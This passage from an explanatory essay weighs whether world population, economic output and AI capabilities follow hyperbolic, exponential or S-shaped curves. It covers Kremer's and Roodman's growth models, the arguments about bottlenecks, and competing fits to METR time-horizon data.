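In 1800 the extra 32² makes almost no difference, since the denominator is 232 instead of 230. In 2030 the denominator is 32 instead of zero, and the population peaks at 8.23 billion. For three centuries, the time the population would take to grow about 2.7-fold at its then-current rate had been shrinking. Yakovenko justifies the cutoff by arguing that this time cannot fall much below a human lifetime. In his equation, its minimum is 64 years. This limit is similar to a minimum generation time for AI.

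### When will the population peak?

Yakovenko's peak is an extrapolation too. He takes its date from the line through the years 1700 to 2000, and his equation has no separate term for births either. The equation also makes the decline mirror the rise, with about 5.8 billion people left in 2062, which would require deaths to outnumber births by about 75 million a year on average.

Recent figures suggest that a peak in 2030 is too early. The UN estimate of 8.3 billion for 2026 is already above his maximum. He used World Bank data, which are slightly lower (8.062 billion for 2023), so the excess alone doesn't show that the peak is too early. But his curve adds only about 30 million people in 2026, and the UN estimates suggest considerably faster growth. Swiaczny explains that the population keeps growing even with smaller families because large generations born earlier are now having children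 and people are living longer.

The United Nations (2024) expects world population to peak in the mid-2080s and decline slightly to 10.2 billion by 2100. Its projection uses births, deaths and migration in each country, which is a better basis than a curve through the totals. The result still depends on assumptions about how many children people will have. The United Nations now puts the chance of a peak this century at 80%, up from about 30% a decade earlier.

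Others expect the peak sooner. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick think global fertility may fall below the replacement level, the number of children needed to keep the population steady, in 2026. 红星新闻's *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (2026) reports that they project a peak in 2056. The UN's low-birth-rate scenario, cited in Wood Mackenzie's *Falling fertility rates threaten long-term energy demand* (2026), gives a similar date.

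| Projection | Peak year | Peak population |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UN main projection | mid-2080s | 10.3 billion |
| Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick | 2056 | 9 billion |
| UN low-birth-rate scenario | 2053 | 8.9 billion |
| Yakovenko | 2030 | 8.23 billion |

In all four, the population never again doubles from its present size.

### Doomsday or progress?

Korotayev's equation for the rate of milestones has almost the same form as the population equation and nearly the same end date. Kurzweil presents the milestones behind it as a record of progress, while von Foerster and colleagues called their curve doomsday. Their descriptions differ because they were counting different things and judged them differently. A reader in 1960 who worried about crowding saw the rising population line as a threat, but someone who thinks that more people means more inventions could welcome it, at least for a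 while.

Opinions about falling birth rates have also changed. In 1960 the authors saw lower birth rates as the way to avoid disaster. *Konec sveta bo nastopil 13. novembra 2026* describes how dozens of countries, including South Korea and Japan, now worry about having too few children. In it, Cohen says that von Foerster's picture was right just as it stopped being right.

It is still unclear how seriously von Foerster meant the date. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* took his equations seriously. Mathematicians and demographers wrote to *Science* calling the work ridiculous, according to Antena 3's *Apocalipsa* (2026), and the authors defended it firmly. MacEachern, who has read von Foerster's papers, notes that von Foerster had trained as a magician and never broke character in public. In an early plan for the article, humanity would "choke" to death. Von Foerster wrote a withering reply to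 one letter before learning that it was a joke, and had to revise it quickly. On 13 November 2026, news sites published articles about why the forecast had failed.

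## Does the history of world output point to an explosion?

World population stopped following a hyperbola when parents began having fewer children. World output could still follow one, because people can get richer without their numbers growing. The historical record gives this idea limited support. Growth in output clearly accelerated between about 1500 and 1960 but hasn't since, and the figures for earlier periods are too poor to show whether that acceleration was part of a longer trend. The case for a future explosion therefore depends mostly on whether AI can take over the research that people do now.

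### More people, more ideas

The usual explanation for the long acceleration comes from Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). Kremer assumed that each person has the same chance of inventing something, so a larger population produces more inventions. Everybody benefits from them because any number of farmers can use the idea of a plough at once, even though only one can use a particular plough.

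His simplest model starts with output, *Y*, which depends on technology, *A*, and population, *p*. The amount of land is fixed:

Y = A × p^α

The exponent α is below 1 because each extra worker on the same land adds less output than the last. Output per person is A / p^(1 − α), which falls as the population grows. Kremer assumed that people have more children whenever they live above subsistence, until crowding brings output per person back down to that level. Better technology then increases the population without making people richer in the long run. If α is two thirds, doubling A lets the same land support eight times as many people.

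If each person produces ideas at a rate *g*, the two growth rates are

growth rate of A = g × p

growth rate of p = g × p / (1 − α)

Doubling the population doubles its growth rate. This is the power-law equation with an exponent of 2, which is almost the same as the doomsday equation but has an economic reason behind it.

Kremer tested whether larger populations grow faster, using 37 estimates of world population going back a million years. Each additional billion people was associated with about 0.52 percentage points more annual growth. That rule gives 0.22% for 1500 and 1.6% for 1960, compared with recorded rates of 0.25% and 2.0%. It is less accurate at the two ends of the record. For 5000 BCE it gives less than a tenth of the recorded rate, and for 1980 it gives 2.3%, compared with an actual rate of 1.8%. The early errors hardly affect the fit, since all ancient growth rates are close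 to zero by modern standards. Kremer found a similar relationship when he left out everything before 200 BCE.

### Regions cut off by the sea

Two things that both rise over time will correlate even if neither causes the other, so Kremer also compared regions. Around 10,000 BCE, melting ice raised the seas and separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island, a small island near Tasmania. People in each region then relied almost entirely on their own inventions until about 1500. If the model is right, the regions with the most land, and so the most people at the start, should have advanced furthest.

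Larger regions had more advanced technology. The Old World ranked first, followed by the Americas with their cities and calendars, then Australia, then Tasmania. Tasmanians lacked the boomerang and the spear-thrower, and had lost the ability to make bone tools. The people of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. If size made no difference, the four inhabited regions would rank in this order by chance one time in 24, or one in 120 with Flinders Island included.

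Kremer also calculated how densely populated each region should have been. He chose the rate of invention to match the Old World's actual density, so only the other three rows test the model.

| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 | Model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018 to 0.074 | 0.031 |

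The model fits Australia and Tasmania well but predicts less than a sixth of the estimated population of the Americas. It also requires a rate of invention about six times higher than the one Kremer got from world population. He suggested that differences in land quality and errors in the starting population might explain part of this.

The comparison is still better evidence than the world total, because it doesn't depend on guesses about how fast ancient economies grew. But five regions is a small sample, and size brings other advantages. For example, a larger landmass has more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate, which would help its inhabitants even if having more inventors made no difference.

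### A series of phases instead of one curve

The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, instead described the same history of world output as a series of phases, each with a constant doubling time. The version he preferred after revising the paper in 2000 has three phases.

| Phase | Doubling time | Became the largest part of output |
| --- | --- | --- |
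| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The last row looks odd, since output was doubling only about every 15 years when Hanson wrote. He explained that the shift from farming to industry was slow and still under way. Another version of his model adds up four exponentials and ends with a 15-year doubling time.

Both versions fit the data with an average error of under 2%, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004. They ought to fit better, however, because each has eight adjustable numbers and a hyperbola has two or three. Hanson also checked how the models would have done in 1900. The sum of four exponentials predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and his preferred version predicted 22-fold. Output actually grew 37-fold.

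Growth could still explode even if world output doesn't follow a single curve. In Hanson's preferred version, output grew roughly 150 to 250 times faster in each new phase than in the one before. If growth sped up that much again, output would double about every two weeks. His estimates for when this might start ran from 1976, which had already passed, to 2120. The estimates rest on two or three earlier transitions, one of which is the change from the growth of animal brains to the growth of human output.

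The preferred version also hasn't matched later data well. A doubling time of 6.3 years means growth of almost 12% a year. If the economy were moving towards that rate, each doubling should take less time than the last, but by Roodman's figures world output took from 2000 to 2019 to double.

### A random model of growth

Roodman returned to the single curve but let chance push output up or down at every moment, as it does with share prices. He wanted to know whether an economy like ours would be bound to explode or would only sometimes. In his simulations, plagues and lucky inventions shift the take-off by thousands of years. One simulated economy explodes by 3000 BCE, and others haven't exploded by 5000 CE.

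In the model, output nearly always explodes eventually. Starting from the world of 10,000 BCE, the median explosion date is 1527. Starting from actual output in 2019, it is 2047, with a 95% confidence range of 16 years either way. The calculated chance that output never explodes is about one in 10⁶⁹. That figure accounts for chance and for errors in the model's estimated numbers, but not for the possibility that growth follows some other rule.

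Roodman tested his model of world output at a series of dates. For each date, he fitted the model only to earlier data, simulated what might come next and checked where actual output fell among the simulations. In 1820, 1870 and 1913, actual output was higher than in at least nine out of ten simulations. At all four dates since 1990, it was unusually low. If the model were right, the results would be scattered evenly, without runs of high or low values. Roodman concluded that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past, and that recent growth has been slower and steadier than the model predicts.

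The straight line on Roodman's log-log chart has the same problem. It rises about 2.5-fold between 2000 and 2019, while actual output doubled. By 2019 the line is climbing by more than 6% a year, while the world economy had averaged about 3.6%. Roodman estimates that the growth rate rises with output to the power 0.55, which makes the exponent *r* in the power-law equation 1.55. Starting from 3.6% growth, the explosion would be 1 / (0.55 × 0.036), or about 50 years, away, which moves its date from 2047 to about 2069. Even this later date assumes that acceleration resumes at once.

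He also found that standard economic models predict explosive growth once people can invest in technology as they invest in factories. Suppose an economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. If all four inputs double in a generation, output quadruples, because people have twice the resources and use them twice as well. With four times as much to invest, people can triple every input in the next generation, and output rises ninefold, from 4 to 36. Economists have usually avoided this result by assuming that technology improves at a fixed pace, regardless of spending.

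When Roodman added natural resources that growth uses up to his model, output took off and then collapsed. He thinks models like his show a system that is prone to instability and might spike or plunge. He doesn't know whether most technological progress is behind us or ahead.

### How good are the figures?

Nobody measured world output before modern times, so researchers mostly estimate it from population. Their population figures often come from the same book, *Atlas of World Population History* by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who acknowledged that they occasionally "pulled numbers out of the sky." Kremer used the book's figures for dates back to 10,000 BCE. DeLong (1998) built an output series on population figures that match Kremer's. Hanson then used DeLong's series with new figures for the earliest dates, and Roodman's series begins with the same 4 million people.

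The estimates of income per person are no more reliable. Hanson (2000) explains that DeLong found a roughly linear relation between the growth rate of world population and income per person from about 1850 to 1950, and used it to estimate earlier incomes from population growth rates. Any acceleration in the population estimates therefore enters the output series twice, as more people and as higher income per person.

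In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) traced Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE to what seems to be one speculative paragraph. He found almost no evidence that the acceleration around the Industrial Revolution continued an older hyperbolic trend. The acceleration could equally have been a single change from slow to fast growth, spread over a few centuries.

The rival estimates in Kremer's appendix show how little the ancient record can settle. The table below combines three sets of estimates with the usual figure of 4 million people in 10,000 BCE.

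| Estimate | People in year 1 | People in 1500 | Yearly growth, 10,000 BCE to year 1 | Yearly growth, year 1 to 1500 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| McEvedy and Jones | 170 million | 425 million | 0.037% | 0.061% |
| Clark | 256 million | 427 million | 0.042% | 0.034% |
| Durand | 300 million | 510 million | 0.043% | 0.035% |

Growth speeds up after year 1 in the first set and slows down in the other two. The 4 million figure is also uncertain, and Kremer mentions estimates of 10 million. If we use 10 million instead, the growth rate in Durand's numbers is about the same in both periods.

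Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who had discussed a draft with Garfinkel, accepted that the estimates for year 1 are probably too noisy to use, but he still preferred the theory of continuous acceleration. He argued that a single curve with random variation needs fewer assumptions than three separate phases, and that growth plainly sped up after 1500, when the data improve. Garfinkel replied that growth would speed up under either theory, because an economy has to accelerate to move from a slow growth rate to a fast one. He also thought that hunting, farming and industrial societies differ so much that it would be surprising if a single equation described them all.

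When Garfinkel fitted Kremer's kind of equation to population before 1700, the growth rate varied with population raised to a power somewhere between −0.2 and 0.5. A power of zero means exponential growth. In the comments on Garfinkel's article, Roodman fairly objected that Garfinkel had mostly tested for a power of 1, as in Kremer's model, although any power above zero makes the curve reach infinity at a finite date. But Garfinkel's range includes both zero and many positive values, so we can't tell from the data before 1700 whether growth was exponential or followed such a curve. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, which supports the idea of a feedback loop, describes the past data as a "reasonable (though ambiguous)" fit, but for the period before 1500 the fit seems more ambiguous than reasonable.

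### Choosing where to count from

A chart Scott Alexander published on Slate Star Codex in 2019 shows doubling times falling along a nearly straight line for thousands of years, then levelling off around 1960, which he called the year the singularity was cancelled. The axis counts years back from 2020, and counting from a different year makes the break look larger or smaller.

How far recent growth falls short of the earlier trend depends on the date from which a log-log chart counts back. Christiano's *Hyperbolic growth* lists how long world output took to double in different periods. From the time of Christ, it took 1,000 years. The doublings that ended in 1900 and 1940 took 40 years each, the next took 20, and the one from 1960 to 1975 took 15. The one after that took 20 years, and the doubling that began in 1995 took longer still. A straight line through the points for the doublings that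 began at the time of Christ and in 1960, extended to 1995, gives a predicted doubling time of about 5 years if the chart counts back from 2020, 8 years if it counts back from 2050, and about 10 if it counts back from 2100. The actual doubling therefore took at least four times as long as predicted on the 2020 chart, but only about twice as long as predicted on the 2100 chart.

Moving the starting date can't remove the slowdown, because the doubling time still rises from 15 years to 20. Alexander mentions that plotting doubling times against the size of the economy, which requires no starting date, gives a similar pattern.

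His claim that the trend always pointed to the early twenty-first century is harder to accept. He thought an ancient Egyptian or a Roman with modern methods would have predicted roughly the same date as a Victorian. But ancient population figures are so uncertain that a Roman couldn't have been sure growth was accelerating at all. In Roodman's simulations, paths with similar early histories explode thousands of years apart.

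### Why growth stopped accelerating

In Kremer's loop, ideas raise output, output feeds more people, and more people have more ideas. The link from output to people broke. Alexander's explanation is that people in rich societies stopped having more children as output grew, so the number of potential inventors no longer rose with the size of the economy.

Kremer's fuller model had predicted something like this. Population can grow only so fast, so once technology improves faster than that, people become richer. Above a certain income they have fewer children, and population growth slows. The long acceleration therefore undermines itself, even without famine or a shortage of land. Biology also limits population growth. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* notes that fertility would have to change radically for population growth to make output double much faster than every 10 to 20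 years.

Machines replaced some of the missing workers, but as Alexander puts it, "tractors can't invent things." Countries also trained a larger share of their people as researchers, which helped for a while, although ideas were becoming harder to find.

The equation from Jones that underlies many AI models shows why this leads to steady growth instead of acceleration. When the number of researchers grows at a constant rate *n*, technology eventually grows at *n* × λ / β, where λ measures the effect of adding researchers and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Kremer's estimates are equivalent to a λ of 1.2 and a β of 0.6, so if the number of researchers grows by 1% a year, technology eventually grows by 2% a year. If growth in the number of researchers falls to 0.5%, technology growth eventually falls to 1%, however large the economy has become.

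Some people expect the acceleration to return. In his post on doubling times, Christiano wrote that the slowdown since 1975 had been long, but that "the smart money is on acceleration eventually continuing." A commenter answered that the world economy had grown by around 6% a year in 1965 and by about 3.5% three doublings later. In the past, three doublings had always brought faster growth, apart from rare fluctuations. This is a serious objection because Christiano prefers to measure history in doublings.

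### Could AI restore the loop?

AI might restore the link between economic output and the number of researchers. A company can't spend its profits on creating more adult scientists next year, but it could buy more computers and run more AI researchers on them. Those researchers would raise output, which could pay for more of them. Alexander thinks this could restart hyperbolic growth even if the AI systems weren't much smarter than people.

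With Kremer's values for λ and β, if AI makes research labour rise in step with technology, the exponent *r* is 1 + λ − β, or 1.6, and the equation reaches infinity in a finite time. Starting from growth of 2% a year, that takes 83 years. If AI also made the research workforce ten times larger at the outset, growth would jump to about 32%, and the time would fall to just over five years. With human researchers, the same values give steady growth. Kremer derived them partly from the ancient population record, so the exact dates are not very reliable.

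In Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth*, Tom Davidson defines explosive growth as more than 30% a year, which would double world output about every 2.6 years. He accepts that income per person in the leading economies has grown at about 2% a year since 1900 and shows no sign of speeding up. His case that explosive growth is plausible this century rests partly on models like Kremer's, in which ideas drive growth and AI can supply the ideas.

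Explosive growth may not require full automation. In the model described in World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, growth becomes explosive once AI does 13% of tasks. This low figure depends on the assumption that plenty of one kind of work can make up for a shortage of another.

### Bottlenecks and demand

Many economists doubt that assumption. Suppose AI does half the economy's tasks, people do the other half, and only the AI half improves. The table compares an economy where the AI tasks can make up for the human ones with one where output needs both. All the amounts start at 1.

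| Output of AI tasks | Total output, AI can make up for people | Total output, both needed | Share of spending on AI tasks, both needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 9% |
| 100 | 10 | 1.98 | 1% |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 2.00 | almost 0% |

(The first total is the square root of the two amounts multiplied together, and the second is their harmonic mean.)

When output needs both the tasks AI does and the tasks people do, a millionfold improvement in half the tasks only doubles total output. As the AI tasks become cheap, buyers spend less of their income on them and more on whatever people still have to do. Once AI output reaches a hundred times its original amount, another 1% of it adds only about 0.01% to the total. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* attributes this argument to Jones and his fellow economist Christopher Tonetti, and acknowledges that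 this "endogenous dampening" would make AI-driven growth trail off.

The ceiling depends on how much work only people can do. If that is a tenth of the economy instead of half, output can rise tenfold before it stops. A tenfold rise over 20 years would mean growth of 12% a year, far faster than the world economy has ever grown. The ceiling also rises whenever AI or a robot takes over another task. Bottlenecks are a good reason to doubt that output will go to infinity, but they keep growth modest only if the remaining human tasks are important and stay hard to automate for a long time.

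Another objection concerns the models themselves. If AI replaces all human labour, output depends only on things people can keep accumulating, such as machines and AI systems. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* points out that whether growth explodes then depends on whether a single exponent is slightly below 1 or slightly above it. The article calls forecasts of explosive growth a trivial consequence of this sensitivity.

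The forecast is sensitive to the exponent, which is a good reason not to trust a precise date for an explosion. But constant exponential growth requires an exponent of exactly 1, which is a stricter condition than the exponent above 1 that an explosion requires. An exponent just below 1 could also allow decades of very fast growth before diminishing returns mattered much. The objection is strongest when the evidence can't show whether the exponent is above or below 1, as with population before 1700.

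Jones expects AI to be the most transformative technology of the modern era but to add only modestly to growth for a decade or two, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026). Christiano illustrated a renewed acceleration with a scenario in which world output doubles between 2025 and 2035, which would take growth of about 7% a year. But he had little idea whether the acceleration would start in 2025, 2045 or 2075, so slow growth up to 2035 would be consistent with both forecasts.

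## Can early data tell whether a curve will level off?

If bottlenecks eventually slow an accelerating quantity, its steep curve will turn out to be the lower half of an S-curve. But that half contains very little information about the height at which the curve will level off. People who fit S-curves to early data often estimate a ceiling that the next few measurements exceed, while people who fit exponentials can miss a real ceiling.

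### The logistic equation

The simplest S-curve, the logistic, adds one term to the equation for exponential growth:

dX/dt = aX(1 − X/M)

*X* is the growing quantity, *a* is its growth rate when it is small, and *M* is the ceiling. While *X* is far below *M*, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is almost exponential. When *X* reaches half of *M*, the growth rate has halved, and at *M* growth stops. If *X* starts at 1, the solution is

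X = M / (1 + (M − 1)e^(−at))

The table shows three quantities that start at 1. Each would double every year if it had no ceiling.

| Year | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 8.0 | 7.9 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 | 24 |
| 8 | 256 | 204 | 72 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 91 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 | 99.7 |

Suppose someone measures the last quantity in year 3 and gets 7.5, with a possible error of 10% either way. The true value could be as low as 6.75, which would mean a ceiling of about 38, or it could be above 8, in which case there may be no ceiling at all. So the measurement is consistent with any ceiling from about 38 to infinity.

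Even this assumes that the observer knows how fast the quantity would grow without a ceiling. In practice, the observer has to estimate that rate from the same data, and a slightly slower exponential can closely match the early part of an S-curve. A quantity that grows by 95.5% a year also reaches 7.5 in year 3, and until then it stays within 2% of the quantity with a ceiling of 100. By year 8 it is at 214, while the quantity with the ceiling is at 72.

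The ceiling becomes much easier to estimate after the midpoint, which this quantity passes between years 6 and 7. The yearly increase is largest there and then starts to shrink. Because a logistic curve is symmetrical, its ceiling is twice its height at the midpoint. Before then, the estimate depends on a slight bend in the curve that measurement errors can easily hide. This is one reason METR doesn't fit logistic curves to its time horizons. It warns that small differences in early data can lead to "wildly different asymptotes."

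### Modis's case for S-curves

Modis, whose milestones Kurzweil used, holds that all natural growth follows S-curves and only looks exponential at first. A successful product, for example, sells faster as word spreads, until most of the people who want one have it. For US oil, an exponential fits total production from 1859 to 1951 about as well as a logistic S-curve does. The two curves separate after that, when the S-curve has reached about 20% of its ceiling, so anyone who fitted an exponential during those ninety years would have chosen the wrong curve despite having good data.

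Kurzweil described US economic output as exponential because his curve had an r² close to 1. Modis objects that r² measures only whether two series rise and fall together. Two straight lines, one almost flat and one almost vertical, are perfectly correlated, yet one describes the other very badly. He instead used chi-square, which adds up the squared distances between the curve and the data. A lower score means a better fit, and the logistic curve scored 1,112 while the exponential scored 3,250.

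Modis is right that a high r² doesn't establish a curve's shape. His comparison somewhat favours the logistic, which has three adjustable numbers to the exponential's two, but one extra number probably doesn't explain a threefold difference. The data most likely did bend. But the curve of an economy that slows from 4% growth to 2% and stays at 2% would also bend, without having any ceiling.

He also tried to estimate how much growth remains when a curve starts to bend. When an S-curve has reached 13% of its ceiling, the corresponding exponential is 15% above it, and he thinks most people would notice the difference. At that point the ceiling is still more than seven times the current level. He argues that the ceiling can't be much further away than that, because growth that has covered less than a tenth of its range cannot yet have a serious impact on society. That is hard to accept, because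 an epidemic that will eventually infect a whole country is already a disaster when it has infected 5%.

Modis's best forecast was about AIDS. Using data up to 1988, when many people feared unlimited spread, he predicted that the disease's share of US deaths would level off at 2.3% in the late 1990s. The share levelled off near that figure by 1995, and better drugs then brought it down.

Other forecasts by Modis failed. In 2012 he allowed for at most an eightfold rise in the number of transistors on a microprocessor, with a ceiling by the late 2020s. Intel's newest chip then had about 3 billion, so the limit was roughly 25 billion. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) gives 114 billion for the best circuit of 2022. That processor joins two chips, but each half is well over the limit. The best circuit of 1972 had 3,500 transistors, so the number doubled about 25 times in 50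 years, which matches the pace of Moore's law. Modis also expected internet use outside the United States and the European Union to reach a ceiling of 33% in about ten years, but the actual figure was nearly twice as high.

World population shows how much the ceiling can depend on the years in the fit. With data from 1900 to 2009, Modis got a curve that levels off below 10 billion. With data since the time of Christ, he got a ceiling of 1.75 trillion, and an uncertainty of up to 75% either way. (He also says that the population had reached 23% of this ceiling, which would put it nearer 26 billion, so one of the two figures must be wrong.)

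### A new technology for each S-curve

Kurzweil accepts that exponential trends eventually turn into S-curves, but he expects this only after the singularity. He argues that as each technology saturates, a new one takes over. His main example is computing, which moved from electromechanical machines to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits while calculations kept getting cheaper.

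New technologies can keep arriving without keeping growth exponential. Suppose one arrives every five years and the first adds 10 units before it saturates. The table shows the total after each technology saturates.

| Technologies so far | Each adds ten times as much as the last | Each adds the same | Each adds half as much |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 110 | 20 | 15 |
| 3 | 1,110 | 30 | 17.5 |
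| 4 | 11,110 | 40 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 111,110 | 50 | 19.4 |

Growth is close to exponential in the first case, linear in the second, and limited to 20 in the third. Kurzweil's reply therefore assumes that each new technology will beat the last by a similar multiple, and that it will be ready in time. Computing met both conditions for about a century, but aircraft didn't. Propellers gave way to turbojets and then to ramjets, which reached about 3,500 km/h. After that, nobody had a strong enough reason to pay for anything faster, and the airspeed record has stood for decades.

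Modis answers that a series of S-curves follows a larger S-curve, which also levels off. In his model, technologies last longest around the middle of the larger curve, and replacements come faster again towards its end. If a worker loading boxes at a computer factory notices product names changing three times as often as before, the technology is about 87% exhausted in this model. Kurzweil treats shrinking gaps between technologies as a sign of acceleration, but Modis argues that they can mean the whole process is running out.

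He applied this to Microsoft Windows. Windows XP had lasted longest, and the next two versions lasted only a little over half as long, so he expected this line of growth to end by the late 2020s. But Windows 10 lasted more than six years, longer than XP. US oil production also rose above its larger curve, at least for a time, when hydraulic fracturing lifted yearly output past its 1970 peak. A chain of technologies can level off, as airspeed did, but the timing of the earlier technologies doesn't reliably predict when that will happen.

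### A model of AI in waves

Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, applied the idea of successive S-curves to AI and came to the opposite conclusion from Kurzweil. They noted that AI had gone through three booms and two slumps since the 1950s, and modelled it as a sum of logistic curves:

L(t) = a₀ + Σ aᵢ / (1 + e^(−(t − mᵢ)/wᵢ))

Each wave *i* has its own ceiling aᵢ, a midpoint mᵢ, when it grows fastest, and a width wᵢ, which sets how long its growth takes. The model was fitted to the total number of well-known AI systems from 1950 to 2023, then checked against the number of AI papers posted online since 2008. In the fit, the present wave grows fastest around 2024 and, without a fundamental innovation, would fade around 2035 to 2040.

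The 2024 peak already looks wrong as a forecast of what AI can do. METR spent eleven weeks in 2026 examining internal data at Anthropic. By October the company's models were improving about twice as fast on well-defined tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR estimated the speed-up at 1.3 to 3 times, so even the low end is an acceleration.

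However, Jin and colleagues counted systems and papers, and growth in those counts could slow while the systems improved faster. Their forecast for the 2030s is also hard to disprove unless people agree beforehand on what would count as a new wave. If AI is still advancing in 2040, someone can say that a fundamental innovation started one. The AI models that companies began training in 2024 to reason step by step might already count as such an innovation.

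### The Wharton fit

In February 2026, *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, a paper from the University of Pennsylvania, challenged METR's exponential trend. METR had written that a logistic curve fitted to its data would have its midpoint far in the future. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted one to the 15 leading models from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and got a midpoint of 6 June 2025, eight months before their paper. Time horizons around that date were about two hours, and a logistic curve levels off at twice its midpoint value, so this one levels off at roughly four hours.

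Their curve matched the data much better than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 compared with 340. But METR had fitted the logarithms of the horizons, while Ge and colleagues fitted the horizons themselves, which gives the newest models nearly all the influence. GPT-4's horizon was 4 minutes, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), and GPT-5's was 137 minutes. A 10% miss on GPT-5 therefore adds over a thousand times as much to the squared error as a 10% miss on GPT-4. As a result, the fit mostly describes the last few models, whose horizons rose in nearly a straight line. A logistic curve is straightest at its midpoint, so the fit placed those models there. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two errors aren't fairly comparable.

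They also proposed a second model, in which a system's horizon depends on its basic ability multiplied by the benefit it gets from reasoning. Each part follows its own S-curve. Basic ability passed its midpoint in November 2024, and reasoning was expected to pass its own in June 2026. This model stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens, unless there is another breakthrough as large as reasoning.

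The simple curve failed almost at once. Its data didn't include Claude Opus 4.5, which METR had measured in December at over four hours. Eleven days after the date on the paper, METR added Claude Opus 4.6. After METR (2026) corrected an error in its method, the model's horizon was just under 12 hours, or a little over 7 hours counting only unpublished tasks. The measurement is very uncertain. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a range of 5 to 66 hours, though even the low end is above the curve's ceiling.

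METR's original exponential was also a poor forecast. If horizons had kept doubling every seven months after GPT-5, they would have reached only about four hours by February 2026.

The second model has to be judged separately, because it predicted no slowdown before the summer. METR's findings at Anthropic are evidence against a plateau since then. Naam presents some evidence on the other side in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. In OpenAI's data on real work inside the company, the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. That is a reason to doubt the extrapolations, but slower growth isn't a plateau, and five months of data are too few to locate a ceiling.

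Ge and colleagues said they wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, rather than make a rigorous forecast. A later version, *Position*, repeats this but has the firmer subtitle "AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially." The more modest claim, that exponential forecasts are fragile, is better supported. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four curves to METR's task results and found that all four described the past equally well.

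| Curve | Horizon reaches one month | Horizon reaches 125 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exponential | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic (faster than exponential) | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Levelling off | almost never | almost never |

The same analysis also fitted a curve that reaches infinity on a specific date. The estimated date barely differed from the author's starting assumption, so the data contained almost no information about the date.

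### How long does an unexplained trend last?

Scott Alexander made the Wharton fit his main example in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (May 2026). He agrees that every exponential eventually becomes an S-curve, or sigmoid, but he objects when people move from "there is a limit somewhere" to "the limit is here". United Nations forecasters kept predicting that birth rates would soon stop falling, but they kept falling. Year after year, energy forecasters expected the growth of solar power to level off, and it didn't.

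Alexander picked these cases because the forecasters were wrong, so they don't show how often people call a limit too early. Extrapolating world population growth from 1960 would have been the opposite mistake. But his logical point doesn't depend on the examples. Even if we know that a ceiling exists, we can't tell whether AI will level off below human ability or far above it without knowing where the ceiling is.

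He thinks the best approach is to understand what drives the trend. For example, *METR Time Horizons* forecasts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027 based on how much companies spend on computing power. They have been rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its successes and failures. Once this is a large share of the total, it can't keep growing so much faster than the total. The forecast could be wrong, but anyone can check its reasoning against spending figures.

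For trends that nobody understands, Alexander recommends Lindy's law, the rule that a trend will last about as long again as it has lasted so far. AI has been improving quickly since about 2019, so by this rule the trend will last about seven more years. The chance that it ends within two years is 22%. This assumes that we are looking at the trend at a random moment in its life. If it ends within two years, it will have lasted less than nine years in all, so we must be in the last two ninths of it, and the chance of that is 2/9. Seven more years is the median rather than the average, and there is a one in four chance that the trend lasts more than another 21 years.

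The rule that a trend will last as long again as it already has can be tested on US oil production, which grew exponentially from 1859 to 1951. In 1880 the rule would have predicted that this growth would end in 1901, 50 years too early. In 1905 it would have been exactly right, and in 1940 it would have predicted 2021, 70 years too late. With any trend, the rule underestimates the total lifespan in the first half and overestimates it in the second. It therefore works as intended only if people ask at random moments, but they tend to ask when a trend has become famous.

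The answer also depends on when the trend began. Alexander says the rule should count from the last time the trend changed shape. *METR Time Horizons* reports that time horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and tenfold a year afterwards, which looks like a change of shape.

| Start of the trend | Age in May 2026 | Median time left | Chance of a change within two years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
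| 2017, Alexander's date for GPT-1 | 9 years | 9 years | 18% |
| 2019, the start of large-scale training | 7 years | 7 years | 22% |
| 2024, when growth sped up | about 2.4 years | about 2.4 years | 45% |

The change could also be upwards, as it was in 2024. Lindy's law is a useful warning against assuming that a trend will stop this year, but it can't support a confident forecast of seven more years.

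### What kind of ceiling?

People who say that AI must level off may have very different limits in mind. Ord lists six.

| Ceiling | Why growth might stop there |
| --- | --- |
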